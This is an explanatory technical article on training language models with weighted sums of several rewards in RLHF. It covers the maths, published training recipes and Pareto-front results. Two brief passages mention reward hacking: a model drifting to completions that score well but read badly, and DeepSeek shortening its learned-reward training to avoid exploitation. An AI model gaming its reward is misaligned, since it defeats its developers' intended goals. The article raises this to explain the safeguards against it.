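# Weighted sums of several rewards in RLHF: uses, failure modes and conditions for global convergence

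## Rewards, policies and the weighted sum

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on scores for its own output. A scoring procedure rates the model's answer to a prompt, and an optimiser adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually want answers to be correct, helpful, harmless and not too long. The usual way to combine these goals is linear scalarization, which means giving each goal its own reward, multiplying each reward by a weight, and training the model on the sum.

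### Where the scores come from

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the classic procedure into three steps. Developers first train a model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences, typically choices between two answers to the same prompt, and fit a second network, the reward model, to those preferences. Finally, they sample new answers from the first model, score them with the reward model, and use the scores to update the first model.

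The Bradley-Terry model is the standard way to turn choices between two answers into numerical rewards. It gives the probability that people prefer answer y_1 to answer y_2 as σ(r(x, y_1) − r(x, y_2)), where x is the prompt, r the reward and σ the logistic function. *MetaAligner* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applies the model to each quality separately. If the two rewards are equal, the probability is 50%, and if the reward for y_1 is higher by 2, it is about 88%. The formula uses only the difference between rewards, so a learned reward has no natural zero.

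A program can score some qualities without a model of human preferences. It can compare the final number in a solution to a maths problem with the known answer, or run generated code against unit tests. The reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, or partial credit for the share of tests passed. Lambert calls this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and notes that most such set-ups don't use a learned reward, though developers can add one by linear combination. The update works the same way with either kind of score.

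### Objectives, score and penalty

Write x for a prompt and y for a completion, the text that the model produces in reply, with T tokens (words or pieces of words). A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the product of those T probabilities is the probability of the whole completion:

π_θ(y | x) = π_θ(y_1 | x) · π_θ(y_2 | x, y_1) · … · π_θ(y_T | x, y_1, …, y_{T−1})

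The model is a policy, meaning a probability distribution over completions for each prompt. θ denotes its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In most reinforcement learning, an agent acts, the world changes, and the agent acts again. In RLHF, an episode usually ends after one prompt and one completion. This is called a bandit problem.

Suppose there are M rewards, r_1 to r_M. Each attaches a number to a single completion. An objective is the average of one reward over the model's current behaviour:

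V_m(θ) = E[r_m(x, y)], with x drawn from the training prompts and y from π_θ

The reward for a given completion stays put during training, while the objective moves as the model changes what it tends to write. Linear scalarization replaces the M rewards by one score with weights w_1 to w_M, and training then tries to raise the expected score V:

s(x, y) = w_1 r_1(x, y) + … + w_M r_M(x, y)

V(θ) = E[s(x, y)] = w_1 V_1(θ) + … + w_M V_M(θ)

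*Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (Lu and Jiang, 2026) uses the same set-up but lets s be any function of the rewards. The last equality above depends on s being a weighted sum. If s were the smallest of the rewards, its average would generally differ from the smallest of the averages.

A made-up coding prompt with ten unit tests illustrates the effect of the weights. Let r_1 be the share of tests that a completion passes and r_2 a brevity reward between 0 and 1. Four sampled completions might score as follows.

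| Completion | Tests passed, r_1 | Brevity, r_2 | s with weights 0.5 and 0.5 | s with weights 0.8 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.76 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| D | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.34 |

Equal weights put B on top. Weights of 0.8 and 0.2 put A there, since its long program passes the most tests.

Training on V alone has a known hazard. A learned reward is only a stand-in for what people want, and a model that drifts far enough from its starting point can find completions that score well and read badly. Developers therefore often add a KL penalty, a cost for moving the policy away from a reference model π_ref, which is usually a frozen copy of the model from before this stage of training. The full goal becomes:

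maximise E[s(x, y)] − β KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

The Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL, is the average of log(π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over the policy's completions. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as those probabilities move apart. For example, if a prompt has only two possible completions and the reference model gives them equal probability, a policy with a 90–10 split has a divergence of about 0.37. With β = 0.1, the penalty is about 0.037, so moving to that split improves the objective only if it raises the expected score by more than this amount.

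Yang and colleagues write the objective for several rewards in this form, with non-negative weights that sum to 1. The fixed sum matters because doubling every weight while leaving β unchanged has the same effect on the best policy as halving β. Without a fixed sum, β alone doesn't determine how strongly the penalty constrains the policy. According to Lambert, many recent training runs on reasoning tasks omit the penalty, partly because rewards checked by rule are harder to game.

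### The training step

The optimiser needs the direction in which a small change of θ raises V. Nobody can sum over all possible completions to find it, but one identity makes sampling enough:

∇V(θ) = E[s(x, y) ∇ log π_θ(y | x)]

This is the policy gradient. The factor ∇ log π_θ(y | x) is the direction in parameter space that makes completion y more likely, and the score scales the step in that direction. The identity follows from the chain rule, because the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. The derivative of an average is therefore another average, which the trainer can estimate by sampling completions from the current model. Estimates made this way are called on-policy.

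Raw scores give noisy gradient estimates. If every score is positive, training pushes up the probability of every sampled completion, and only the differences in the strength of the push carry information. Trainers therefore subtract a baseline, such as the average score for that prompt, and use the difference, called the advantage. A baseline that does not depend on the sampled completion leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because the probabilities of all completions sum to 1 and their gradients therefore sum to 0.

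Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gets its baseline by sampling a group of completions to the same prompt. The advantage of completion i is

A_i = (s_i − mean of the group's scores) / standard deviation of the group's scores

With equal weights, the four completions in the table have advantages of about −0.58, 1.73, −0.58 and −0.58, so the update favours only B. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the advantages become 1.10, 0.73, −0.37 and −1.46, and A goes from being discouraged to being the most encouraged. When all completions in a group score the same, every advantage is zero and the prompt provides no training signal. Lambert reports that many teams therefore keep only problems that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time.

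Sampling is slow, so trainers commonly take up to four gradient steps on one batch, and after the first step the batch comes from a slightly outdated policy. GRPO corrects for this by weighting each completion (in practice, each token) by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. It also uses clipping, a safeguard from an earlier algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). Clipping sets an item's gradient to zero once its ratio rises above 1 + ε when the advantage is positive, or falls below 1 − ε when the advantage is negative, where ε is a set margin.

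### Pareto dominance

A single score ranks all policies from worst to best. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) explain in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that several objectives do not give such a ranking, because one policy may score higher on accuracy and another on brevity, and which is better depends on how the two are traded off.

Two outcomes can still be compared when one Pareto dominates the other, meaning that it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. In the table, B dominates C because it passes more tests and is a shorter program. None of A, B and D dominates another, since in each pair one outcome is better on one reward and worse on the other. The outcomes that no other outcome dominates form the Pareto front, where no objective can improve without another getting worse. The same definition applies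 to policies if we compare their objectives V_1 to V_M instead of the rewards of single completions.

If every weight is strictly positive, any policy that maximises the weighted sum lies on the Pareto front of the available policies. Emmerich and Deutz (2018) prove this by contradiction for minimisation in *A tutorial on multiobjective optimization*, and the same argument works for maximisation with the signs reversed. Let π maximise w_1 V_1 + … + w_M V_M, and suppose that another available policy π′ dominates it. Then V_m(π′) ≥ V_m(π) for every m, with strict inequality for at least one m. Because every weight is positive, multiplying each inequality by its weight and adding them shows that π′ has a strictly larger sum than π. This contradicts the assumption that π maximises the sum.

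The guarantee applies only to the top of the ranking. For example, with equal weights, the dominated completion C scores 0.55, the same as A and D, which nothing dominates. The guarantee also requires positive weights. If brevity has weight zero, a rambling program and a terse one that both pass nine tests tie for first place, and training may settle on the rambling one.

With a KL penalty, the proof still holds if closeness to the reference model counts as another objective, with weight β. It fails for the rewards alone, because a policy farther from the reference model might be better on every reward and still have a lower total score after subtracting the penalty.

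The proof shows that every maximiser is on the front, but not that every point on the front maximises some weighted sum. The points that maximise a weighted sum with non-negative weights are called supported points.

### Linear in the policy, non-convex in the parameters

The proof assumes that training has found a maximiser. The difficulty of finding one depends on what one treats as the optimisation variable.

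Suppose first that it is the policy itself, the list of probabilities. For a single prompt,

V = the sum over all completions y of π(y | x) · s(x, y)

V is linear in the policy because it is a sum of the policy's probabilities, each multiplied by a fixed number. For example, if a fair coin toss decides which of two policies answers each prompt, the expected score is the average of the two policies' expected scores. From any policy that scores below the best, shifting some probability towards the best policy raises V, so every local maximum is also a global maximum. Subtracting the KL penalty preserves this property because the divergence is convex in the policy, which makes the difference concave.

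An optimiser, though, can change the probabilities only through θ. A softmax turns the model's raw scores for the options (the logits) into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. That step alone destroys the easy shape. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) gives an example small enough to check by hand, with three options that have rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1 and one logit each.

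V is not concave in the logits, even with a single prompt, three options and no network. With logits (0, 0, 0), the options are equally likely and V is 0.6667. With logits (ln 9, ln 16, ln 25), the probabilities are 0.18, 0.32 and 0.50, and V is 0.5180. The average of the two values is 0.5923. The logits halfway between the two settings, (ln 3, ln 4, ln 5), give probabilities of 0.25, 0.333 and 0.417 and a V of 0.5917. A concave function never falls below the straight line between two of its points, but V does here, by less than a thousandth. Averaging the two sets of probabilities instead of the logits gives a V equal to the average, 0.5923.

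Optimisers call such a problem non-convex, since they usually write problems as minimisation and turn the function upside down. Mei and colleagues also give the gradient in this small setting. In the notation used here, the derivative of V with respect to the logit of option a is

π(a) · (s(a) − V)

which is the option's probability times its advantage. An excellent completion that the model almost never writes therefore has almost no pull on its own logit, and the ground can be nearly flat a long way from the top. In a real language model the parameters do not come one to a completion, either. The same parameters shape every token of every answer, so an update that makes one completion likelier alters the probabilities of many others.

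Without convexity, training is not guaranteed to reach the best score, though it still may. Some non-convex problems satisfy other conditions that restore the guarantee, such as the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition, an inequality that keeps the gradient from being zero anywhere below the best score. Linear scalarization can therefore fail in two ways. The policy with the highest weighted score may not be one that the developers would have chosen, or training may gradually worsen performance on an objective or stall before reaching the highest weighted score.

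## How weighted sums are used in alignment training

Developers who train a language model on several rewards usually set the weights before training and keep them fixed. *SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026), which proposes changing the weights during training, calls this the prevailing practice.

Once a developer has chosen the rewards, their ranges need to be comparable. In a tool-calling task that He and colleagues use, correctness runs from −3 to 3 and format from 0 to 1, so with equal weights, correctness can change the sum by six times as much as format can. The developer then picks the weights, and the optimiser trains on the weighted sum s exactly as it would on a single reward.

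### Published recipes

Yang and colleagues ran an early version of this procedure to compare with their own method. They trained one reward model per objective, each starting from GPT-2 Large, a small language model. They then fine-tuned Llama 2 Chat 7B, an open model from Meta, on the best-ranked answers in their data, and trained it with PPO on the weighted sum minus a KL penalty. They weighted the objectives equally, giving a third each to harmlessness, helpfulness and humour on one dataset and a quarter each to four objectives on another.

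On the first dataset, GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the model's answers to the dataset's reference answers 77.5% of the time on humour and 62.8% on harmlessness, but only 51.2% on helpfulness. A model trained by supervised learning on answers labelled with their scores reached 75% on helpfulness. It needed 247 GPU-hours across both datasets, compared with 1,892 for the reinforcement-learning model. Yang and colleagues blame the equal weights for the low helpfulness figure. That is plausible, but their comparison includes no other weighting, and a badly tuned PPO run would look the same.

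Reports on reasoning models describe simpler recipes, which mostly use rules instead of reward models. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on the equally weighted sum of an accuracy reward and a format reward for putting the reasoning between designated tags. R1-Zero reasoned well but mixed Chinese and English, so for R1 DeepSeek added a third reward, the share of words in the written reasoning that are in the target language. This reward slightly lowered performance in comparison runs, but DeepSeek kept it because it made the reasoning more readable.

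DeepSeek instead scored each answer to a general prompt with either a helpfulness or a safety reward model, depending on which set the prompt came from. The trade-off between the two rewards therefore depends on the mix of prompts. If a share p of these prompts comes from the safety set, the expected score is p times the average safety reward on those prompts plus 1 − p times the average helpfulness reward on the others. Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) deliberately set weights this way in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, where they train translation models by sampling each language pair in proportion to its weight. DeepSeek used the learned rewards only in the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training on them could lead to reward hacking, where the model exploits flaws in the reward instead of giving better answers.

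*Magistral* (2025), Mistral's report on its first reasoning model, gives the value of every reward term. A completion gets 0.1 for the required format, 0.9 for a correct answer and 0.1 if the problem, the reasoning and the answer are all in the same language. It loses up to 0.1 as it approaches the length limit. A correct answer in the right format therefore scores at least 0.9 and a wrong one at most 0.2, so the format and language rewards cannot make up for a wrong answer. Mistral dropped the KL penalty, partly to save the compute needed to keep a reference model.

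Format is an exception to summing because it acts as a gate on the other rewards. A completion that breaks Mistral's format rules gets 0 and no further grading, even if its answer is correct. *R3S* (2026), on multilingual reasoning, extends this gating to language and repetition. An output that fails any check earns 0, while one that passes them all earns 1 for a correct answer and 0.1 for a wrong one. No choice of weights reproduces this rule, because correctness adds 0.9 when the checks pass and nothing when they fail.

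Microsoft's *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) gives weights of 8/13 for accuracy and 1/13 for a penalty on repeated phrases. They don't sum to 1, but GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels any common factor, so only the ratio of 8 to 1 matters. Length modifies the accuracy reward instead of having its own weight. A correct answer earns 1 up to 25,600 tokens and then gradually less, down to 0.5 at the limit of 31,744. A wrong answer earns close to −1 if it is very short and −0.5 once it reaches 3,702 tokens. Microsoft wanted concise correct answers and more thinking on the problems that the model gets wrong. A separate length term with one fixed weight would favor either shorter answers or longer ones, whether or not they were correct.

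*Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) presents a safety recipe for models that use tools. Its score adds an alignment reward between 0 and 3 to a format reward between 0 and 2, then subtracts a length penalty. The terms have no explicit weights, so their ranges determine how much each one counts. The penalty starts when a turn passes 400 tokens and grows by 1 for every further 400, with no upper limit. A turn of 1,600 tokens therefore incurs a penalty of 3, equal to the full range of the alignment reward.

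### Adding rewards, advantages or gradients

Most of these recipes add the rewards of each completion. A trainer could also compute a separate advantage for each reward and add those, or compute a separate gradient for each objective and add those. If the baseline is simply the group's average, all three give the same update. Write r̄_m for the group's average of reward m, s̄ for its average score, and A_m = r_m − r̄_m for the advantage on reward m alone. Then

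w_1 A_1 + … + w_M A_M = s − s̄

because the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages. The policy gradient is linear in the advantage, so the gradients add up in the same way:

w_1 ∇V_1 + … + w_M ∇V_M = ∇V

Completion A in the coding example illustrates the first equation. It is 0.325 above the group's average on tests and 0.4 below it on brevity. With weights of one half, these differences add up to −0.0375, which is also the difference between its weighted score of 0.55 and the group's average weighted score of 0.5875.

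Dividing by the standard deviation breaks the equality, because the spread of a sum depends on how the rewards vary together. GRPO adds the rewards before dividing. GDPO, a variant that He and colleagues also test, normalises each reward separately and then adds them. In the coding example, GRPO gives A, C and D identical advantages, while GDPO gives D a slightly higher advantage than C, and C a slightly higher one than A.

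After the first gradient step on a batch, clipping the summed objective can also give a different gradient from clipping each objective separately. Suppose a token's probability has already risen past the clipping margin, and its weighted advantages are +1 for accuracy and −0.5 for brevity. Their sum is positive, so clipping removes the token's entire gradient. If the trainer clips each objective separately, only the accuracy part is removed, and the brevity part still pushes the probability down.

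Computing separate gradients is worthwhile only if the trainer does something with them besides adding them. For example, *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides each gradient by its length before applying the user's weights, which amounts to a weighted sum whose weights change at every step.

### Where the weights come from

The ratio of two weights determines how much of one reward makes up for a loss in the other. With weights of 0.8 for tests and 0.2 for brevity, passing one more test out of ten makes up for a loss of 0.4 points of brevity, compared with 0.1 points under equal weights.

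Equal weights are the usual default, and they let the scoring scales determine how much each reward counts relative to the others. *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* (2026) scores accuracy and format as 0 or 1 each and adds them, so a correct answer without the required reasoning section gets a total of 1, the same as a wrong answer in perfect format. According to *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to replicate DeepSeek's model, some projects score a failure as 0 and others as −1. Changing the failure score from 0 to −1 doubles the gap between success and failure, which has the same effect on the advantages as doubling that reward's weight.

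Other developers set the weights by hand. *Train Long, Think Short* (2025), for example, uses separate weights for correctness, length and format, and varies them between experiments. Developers who do this assume they can judge in advance how much of one reward to give up for another. That judgment is easier when one goal clearly comes first, as correctness does for Mistral, than when the choice is between helpfulness and harmlessness.

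In a sweep, the developer trains one model per weighting, compares the results and picks a model, so the trade-off between rewards can be judged after seeing its effects. Xin and colleagues did this for pairs of languages, varying the share of English–French examples from 10% to 90%. The number of models to train grows quickly with the number of rewards. In steps of 0.1, there are 9 ways to divide a total weight of 1 between two rewards so that each gets some, 36 ways for three rewards and 84 for four. *AutoScale* (2025), which proposes a way to find the weights within a single run, calls finding good weights efficiently a major open challenge.

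Li and colleagues describe the weights as a user preference vector, so the user decides how much of one reward to trade for another. But a user who asks for 70% helpfulness and 30% harmlessness is weighting the scores of two reward models, and probably doesn't know the scale of either. The same weights can produce a cautious model or a reckless one depending on those scales.

Serving many users this way would take many training runs, unless one model can cover several weightings. Paunova (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Multi-Objective Alignment Techniques for Large Language Models*, describes two ways to do this. A developer can draw weights w at random during training and give them to the model with each prompt, so that the model learns a policy π(y | x, w) and the user can choose w afterwards. Alternatively, the developer can train one model per reward from a common starting point and average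 their parameters in proportion to the user's weights. Averaging takes no further training, but whether it works has to be tested, because the output probabilities are not linear in the parameters and an equal average of two models may not behave like a compromise between them. Yang and colleagues tried something related to the first approach in the supervised comparison mentioned above. They put each training answer's reward values into its prompt and asked for the highest values at test time.

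### The practical case for plain sums

Users of the method mostly cite its stability and low computing requirements. *AHA* (2025), on a system that picks out highlights in video, defends fixed weights as stable, scalable and free of the computation that reweighting adds at each step. Training on s takes one backward pass (the pass through the network that computes the derivatives) per batch, while methods that compare the objectives' gradients typically need a gradient for each objective. Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, measured the difference on 50 simulated robot tasks. One run took about 15 hours with the plain sum and more than a week with three of the specialised optimisers. Storing M full gradients of a large model also takes M times the memory of one, which is why Li and colleagues compute theirs only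 for the model's last layer.

A sum is also easy to inspect. Under Mistral's recipe, a response gets a total of 0.2 only if its answer is wrong but its format is right, its language is consistent and its length is acceptable. Since V is the weighted sum of the objectives, a developer who plots each V_m during training can see which one raised the total.

The main evidence that weighted sums perform competitively comes from multi-task learning, where one network learns several tasks and the trainer adds up their losses (error measures to minimise). By 2022 researchers had proposed many specialised optimisers for this setting, usually reporting that they beat the plain, unweighted sum. Kurin and colleagues compared several of them with the plain sum on image and robot tasks, and none was consistently better. They argue that the specialised methods mainly reduce overfitting. The plain sum performed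 as well once it had standard protection against overfitting, such as dropout or early stopping.

Xin and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with tuned weights. In their English–French and English–Chinese translation experiments, the results of every specialised optimiser fell on the trade-off curve produced by sweeping fixed weights. Computing a gradient per task also cut training speed from about 12 steps a second to 5. A model four times as deep, trained with a plain sum, ran at roughly that slower speed, and the larger models improved the whole curve. They also suspect that earlier gains came partly from poorly tuned baselines. Trying only a few learning rates caused six to seven times as much variation in the results as changing the random seed.

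In *Uniform Loss vs. Specialized Optimization*, Gama and Grassi (2025) replied that the earlier tests had been too easy. On harder problems, they found the following average changes relative to networks trained on one task each.

| Problem | Equal weights | Chosen fixed weights | Best specialised optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify one handwritten digit and redraw another | −9.0% | −3.3% | −2.1% |
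| Three tasks on street scenes | −5.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Eleven properties of molecules | −135.7% | −53.7% | −53.6% |

Equal weights do badly here, but well-chosen fixed weights come close to the best optimiser. However, Gama and Grassi found those weights by first running a specialised optimiser, then trained again with the weights it settled on held fixed. On the molecules, a set of weights from a different learning rate gave results between about −50% and −95%. The studies therefore agree more than their titles suggest. A fixed sum can match the specialised methods with the right weights, but equal weights are sometimes far from right.

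These results carry over to language models only in part. Gama and Grassi tested only supervised learning, where the model's behavior doesn't change the training data. In the robot experiments, each task had its own episodes, which is closer to DeepSeek's split between helpfulness and safety prompts than to four rewards on one answer. He and colleagues compared methods directly on language models, using format and correctness rewards for tool calls. GRPO on the plain sum raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on a tool-calling benchmark from 31.3% to 32.6%, while the best of five more elaborate variants raised it to 34.0%. For a 3-billion-parameter model, the plain sum raised accuracy from 34.6% to 36.3%, and the best variant raised it to 36.6%. The differences are small in absolute terms, but the best variant improved the smaller model by more than twice as much as the plain sum did.

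## Which trade-offs a weighted sum can reach

When the Pareto front is non-convex, linear scalarization cannot reach some of the best trade-offs with any choice of weights, and it is often criticized for this. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, write that fixed weights "provably fail to capture non-convex Pareto fronts", and give this as a reason to change the weights during training. Whether the problem arises for a language model depends on which policies are available and on whether the developer cares about average rewards or single answers.

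### Supported and unsupported points

On a plot with one objective on each axis, all outcomes with the same weighted score c lie on the line w_1 V_1 + w_2 V_2 = c, and the weights determine its slope. Raising c moves the line outwards, and the best outcome for those weights is the last one the line touches. A point is supported if the line touches it last for at least one choice of non-negative weights. A point in a dent in the front is unsupported, because for any such weights the line passes it before reaching at least one of the outcomes at the dent's edges.

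Suppose a user asks about a risky topic and the model has three possible completions. A full answer scores 1 on helpfulness and 0 on harmlessness, a refusal scores 0 and 1, and a careful partial answer scores 0.4 on both. None dominates another. With weight w on helpfulness and 1 − w on harmlessness, the weighted sum is w for the full answer, 1 − w for the refusal and 0.4 for the partial answer. The larger of w and 1 − w is always at least 0.5, so no value of w gives the partial answer the highest weighted sum.

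It would need 0.5 on both rewards just to tie. In the earlier coding example, program B scores 0.7 on both rewards, above the equivalent threshold of 0.55 on both, which is the point halfway between A and D. B wins for any weight on tests between about 0.29 and 0.71.

Someone may still want an unsupported outcome. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a mining company that can send its equipment to a site with one mineral, a site with another, or one with smaller amounts of both. The owner may prefer the mixed site because it partly satisfies clients with different interests, even if no pair of mineral prices would make it the most profitable. An owner with that preference is not maximising any weighted sum.

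### Averages over stochastic policies

So far we have assumed that the model always gives the same completion, but a language model can give different completions to the same prompt. If it writes the full answer half the time and refuses half the time, its expected rewards are (0.5, 0.5), which are higher than the partial answer's on both objectives. The partial answer is therefore no longer on the Pareto front once such mixtures are allowed.

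In general, every objective is linear in the policy's probabilities, so the expected rewards of a mixture of two policies lie on the line segment between those of the two policies. The set of achievable expected rewards therefore contains the line segment between any two of its points, which means it is convex. For one prompt with finitely many completions, the set is a polytope (a shape with flat sides), and each corner comes from a deterministic policy.

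If the achievable set is convex, every point on its Pareto front is supported. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, proves this with a separating surface. For any point v on the front, the outcomes that beat v on every objective form a convex region that contains no achievable outcome. Because this region and the achievable set are both convex and share no point, a flat surface can separate them, and the coefficients in its equation serve as the weights. None of the weights is negative, because the region of better outcomes extends without limit in the direction of every objective. With these weights, no achievable outcome has a higher sum than v. If the achievable set is a polytope, the weights can all be chosen to be strictly positive.

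In reinforcement learning with many steps, convexity is less obvious, because randomising separately at each step differs from choosing one policy at random at the start. Lu, Herman and Yu (2023) prove in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that the set of achievable values is convex for policies that may randomise at each step. They report that researchers had believed for more than a decade that the set was irregular. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) show in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* that it is also a polytope.

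The case is easier for a language model that answers one prompt with one completion. It writes token by token, but each token depends on the earlier ones, so the model can reproduce a single coin toss. In the example, the opening words determine whether the completion is an answer or a refusal, and the later tokens follow from them.

Averaging over prompts has much the same effect without any randomness. If 1,000 prompts have the same three possible completions, a deterministic model can answer 500 of them and refuse the other 500, again averaging (0.5, 0.5). Roijers and colleagues describe a similar case in which an agent repeatedly chooses between rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). Alternating between (3, 0) and (0, 3) beats always taking (1, 1), unless the agent heavily discounts later rewards.

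### A mixture is not a balanced answer

The convexity result concerns averages, but each user reads one answer. Suppose the careful partial answer improves to 0.5 on both rewards. A model that always gives it has the same expected rewards, V_1 and V_2, as a model that answers half of the risky questions recklessly and refuses the rest. Every weighted sum is therefore the same for both models, so training on the sum does not favor the careful one. If the careful answer scores only 0.4 on both rewards, training favors the other model.

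Roijers and colleagues note that choosing a patient's treatment by coin toss may be inappropriate, however good the average outcome. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Distributional Pareto-Optimal Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, address this kind of problem by redefining Pareto optimality to compare whole distributions of returns instead of expected returns. They give autonomous driving as an example where the distribution matters.

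A developer who wants balanced answers can build that preference into the score of each completion, before any averaging. If the score is the smaller of the two rewards, the full answer and the refusal both get 0 and the original partial answer gets 0.4, so the partial answer wins. But averaging each reward first and then taking the smaller average gives 0.5 for the mixture and 0.4 for the partial answer, so the mixture wins again. Mistral's format gate is also a nonlinear rule applied to single completions.

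### How the weights map to outcomes

Even when every point on the front is supported, choosing weights may be a poor way to reach a particular point. If the policy can only give the full answer or refuse, and there is no KL penalty, the optimal policy always gives the full answer when w is above 0.5 and always refuses when w is below 0.5. At exactly 0.5, all mixtures of the two tie, and training could end at any of them.

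Lu, Herman and Yu show that almost all weights select a corner of the achievable set. The few that select an edge are useless in practice, because a tiny error in the weights moves the best outcome to a corner. Klemenc and Scagliotti (2026), in *Trade-off Invariance for Weighted Scalarizations in Multi-Objective Optimization*, prove a related result without assuming convexity. For almost every choice of positive weights, all the best solutions have the same objective values. With two objectives, the exceptional weight ratios are at most countable, so they include no continuous range.

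The KL penalty replaces the jump with a smooth curve. For a single prompt, the penalised goal, E[s(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref), has a closed-form solution:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(s(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. To see why, solve this equation for the score, which gives s(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. Substituting that into the goal turns it into

β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

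The term β log Z doesn't depend on π. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the only maximiser.

If the reference model is equally likely to produce the full answer and the refusal, the formula gives the full answer a probability of σ((2w − 1)/β), where σ is the logistic function. The table compares two values of β.

| Weight on helpfulness, w | Probability of full answer, β = 0.1 | Probability of full answer, β = 1 |
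|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.00 | 0.35 |
| 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.40 |
| 0.4 | 0.12 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.88 | 0.55 |
| 0.7 | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.65 |

At β = 0.1, evenly spaced weights give unevenly spaced outcomes. If a developer trains nine models with weights from 0.1 to 0.9, six of them will either answer or refuse at least 98% of the time. Probabilities of 25% and 75% require weights of about 0.445 and 0.555. Near the middle, changing the weight by 0.01 changes the probability by about 5 percentage points.

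A larger β makes the curve gentler but limits its range. At β = 1, putting all the weight on helpfulness raises the probability to only 73%. Lu, Herman and Yu found the same tension with an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for staying random. For a single prompt, this bonus is equivalent to a KL penalty with a uniform reference model. They prove that with the bonus, each set of positive weights has exactly one best outcome, which moves continuously as the weights change. On a simulated hopping robot, stronger bonuses made training faster and more stable, but the strongest they tried lowered the final performance.

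The reference model also shifts the curve, so equal weights need not produce an even split. If the reference model gives the full answer 90% of the time, a model trained with equal weights will too, and an even split requires a weight of about 0.39 on helpfulness.

An unsupported completion can keep substantial probability if the reference model favors it strongly enough. Suppose the reference model gives the original partial answer a probability of 0.8 and the full answer and the refusal 0.1 each. With equal weights and β = 0.1, the partial answer keeps a probability of about 0.6, compared with zero without the penalty.

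Across a real set of prompts, the change is usually less abrupt than for one prompt. If the full answer gains d_1 in helpfulness over the refusal and loses d_2 in harmlessness, their weighted sums are equal at w = d_2/(d_1 + d_2). The average changes gradually when this ratio varies widely across prompts, because the preferred response then switches at different weights, but if most prompts have similar ratios, it switches for most of them at about the same weight.

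### Sources of the disagreement

Published results seem to conflict. *Panacea* (2024), which trains one language model to adapt to any set of preference weights, reports convex fronts "in accordance with the theory" on problems with up to ten objectives. *Barriers to Pareto Steerability* (ICLR 2026) instead reports difficulty steering a model along the Pareto front. Much of the conflict comes from different assumptions about which policies are available and whether training finds the best one.

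One such assumption is that the policy must be deterministic. Lu, Wang and colleagues cite an earlier version of the survey by Roijers and colleagues for their claim about non-convex fronts, but the survey says the problem arises only for deterministic policies. It concludes that if stochastic policies are allowed, the supported deterministic policies and their mixtures are enough, even for users with nonlinear preferences over the averages. Qiu and colleagues also prove that weighted sums can reach the whole front with stochastic policies, and give a counterexample for deterministic ones.

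Language models normally sample their output, so the result for stochastic policies applies during training. That can change at deployment if the developer uses greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token. For example, if a model has learned to answer 51% of the time and refuse 49%, and it makes that choice at the first token, it would always answer under greedy decoding.

The network can also cause a dent in the Pareto front, but only if it cannot represent some mixtures of policies. Lu, Wang and colleagues point out that the map from parameters to objectives is highly nonlinear and non-convex, but that alone doesn't create a dent. A softmax with one logit per completion is also nonlinear, yet its logits can approximate every policy, so the expected rewards still form a convex set.

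Suppose a model writes two tokens, each either A or B, without access to the first when it writes the second, so it writes A with the same probability p both times. One reward is 1 for AA and the other is 1 for BB, and both are 0 otherwise. The expected rewards are p² and (1 − p)². At p = 0.5 they are only 0.25 each, and every weighted sum is highest at p = 0 or p = 1. A model with access to its first token can write A or B first with equal probability and then repeat it, which gives 0.5 on both rewards. Real language models have access to their earlier tokens, but limited capacity could have a similar effect in less obvious ways.

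Training may also stop before it reaches the maximum. Lu, Wang and colleagues compared a plain weighted sum with a method that keeps the same weights but multiplies the whole score by a larger factor when the latest checkpoint extends the Pareto front found so far. They used an 8-billion-parameter model on maths problems. In a GRPO run that emphasised accuracy, the method raised accuracy from 0.832 to 0.850 and clarity from 0.962 to 0.970, and cut the average response from 701 tokens to 619. These figures are averages over the non-dominated checkpoints of each run. With equal weights, clarity rose but accuracy fell from 0.832 to 0.825.

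An improvement on every objective is poor evidence that the Pareto front has a non-convex region. Multiplying the weighted sum by a positive number doesn't change which policy maximizes it, and if the plain run had found that policy, no available policy could have beaten it on every objective. The gain more likely means that the plain run had not converged, though the comparison uses test problems and response length instead of the exact training rewards.

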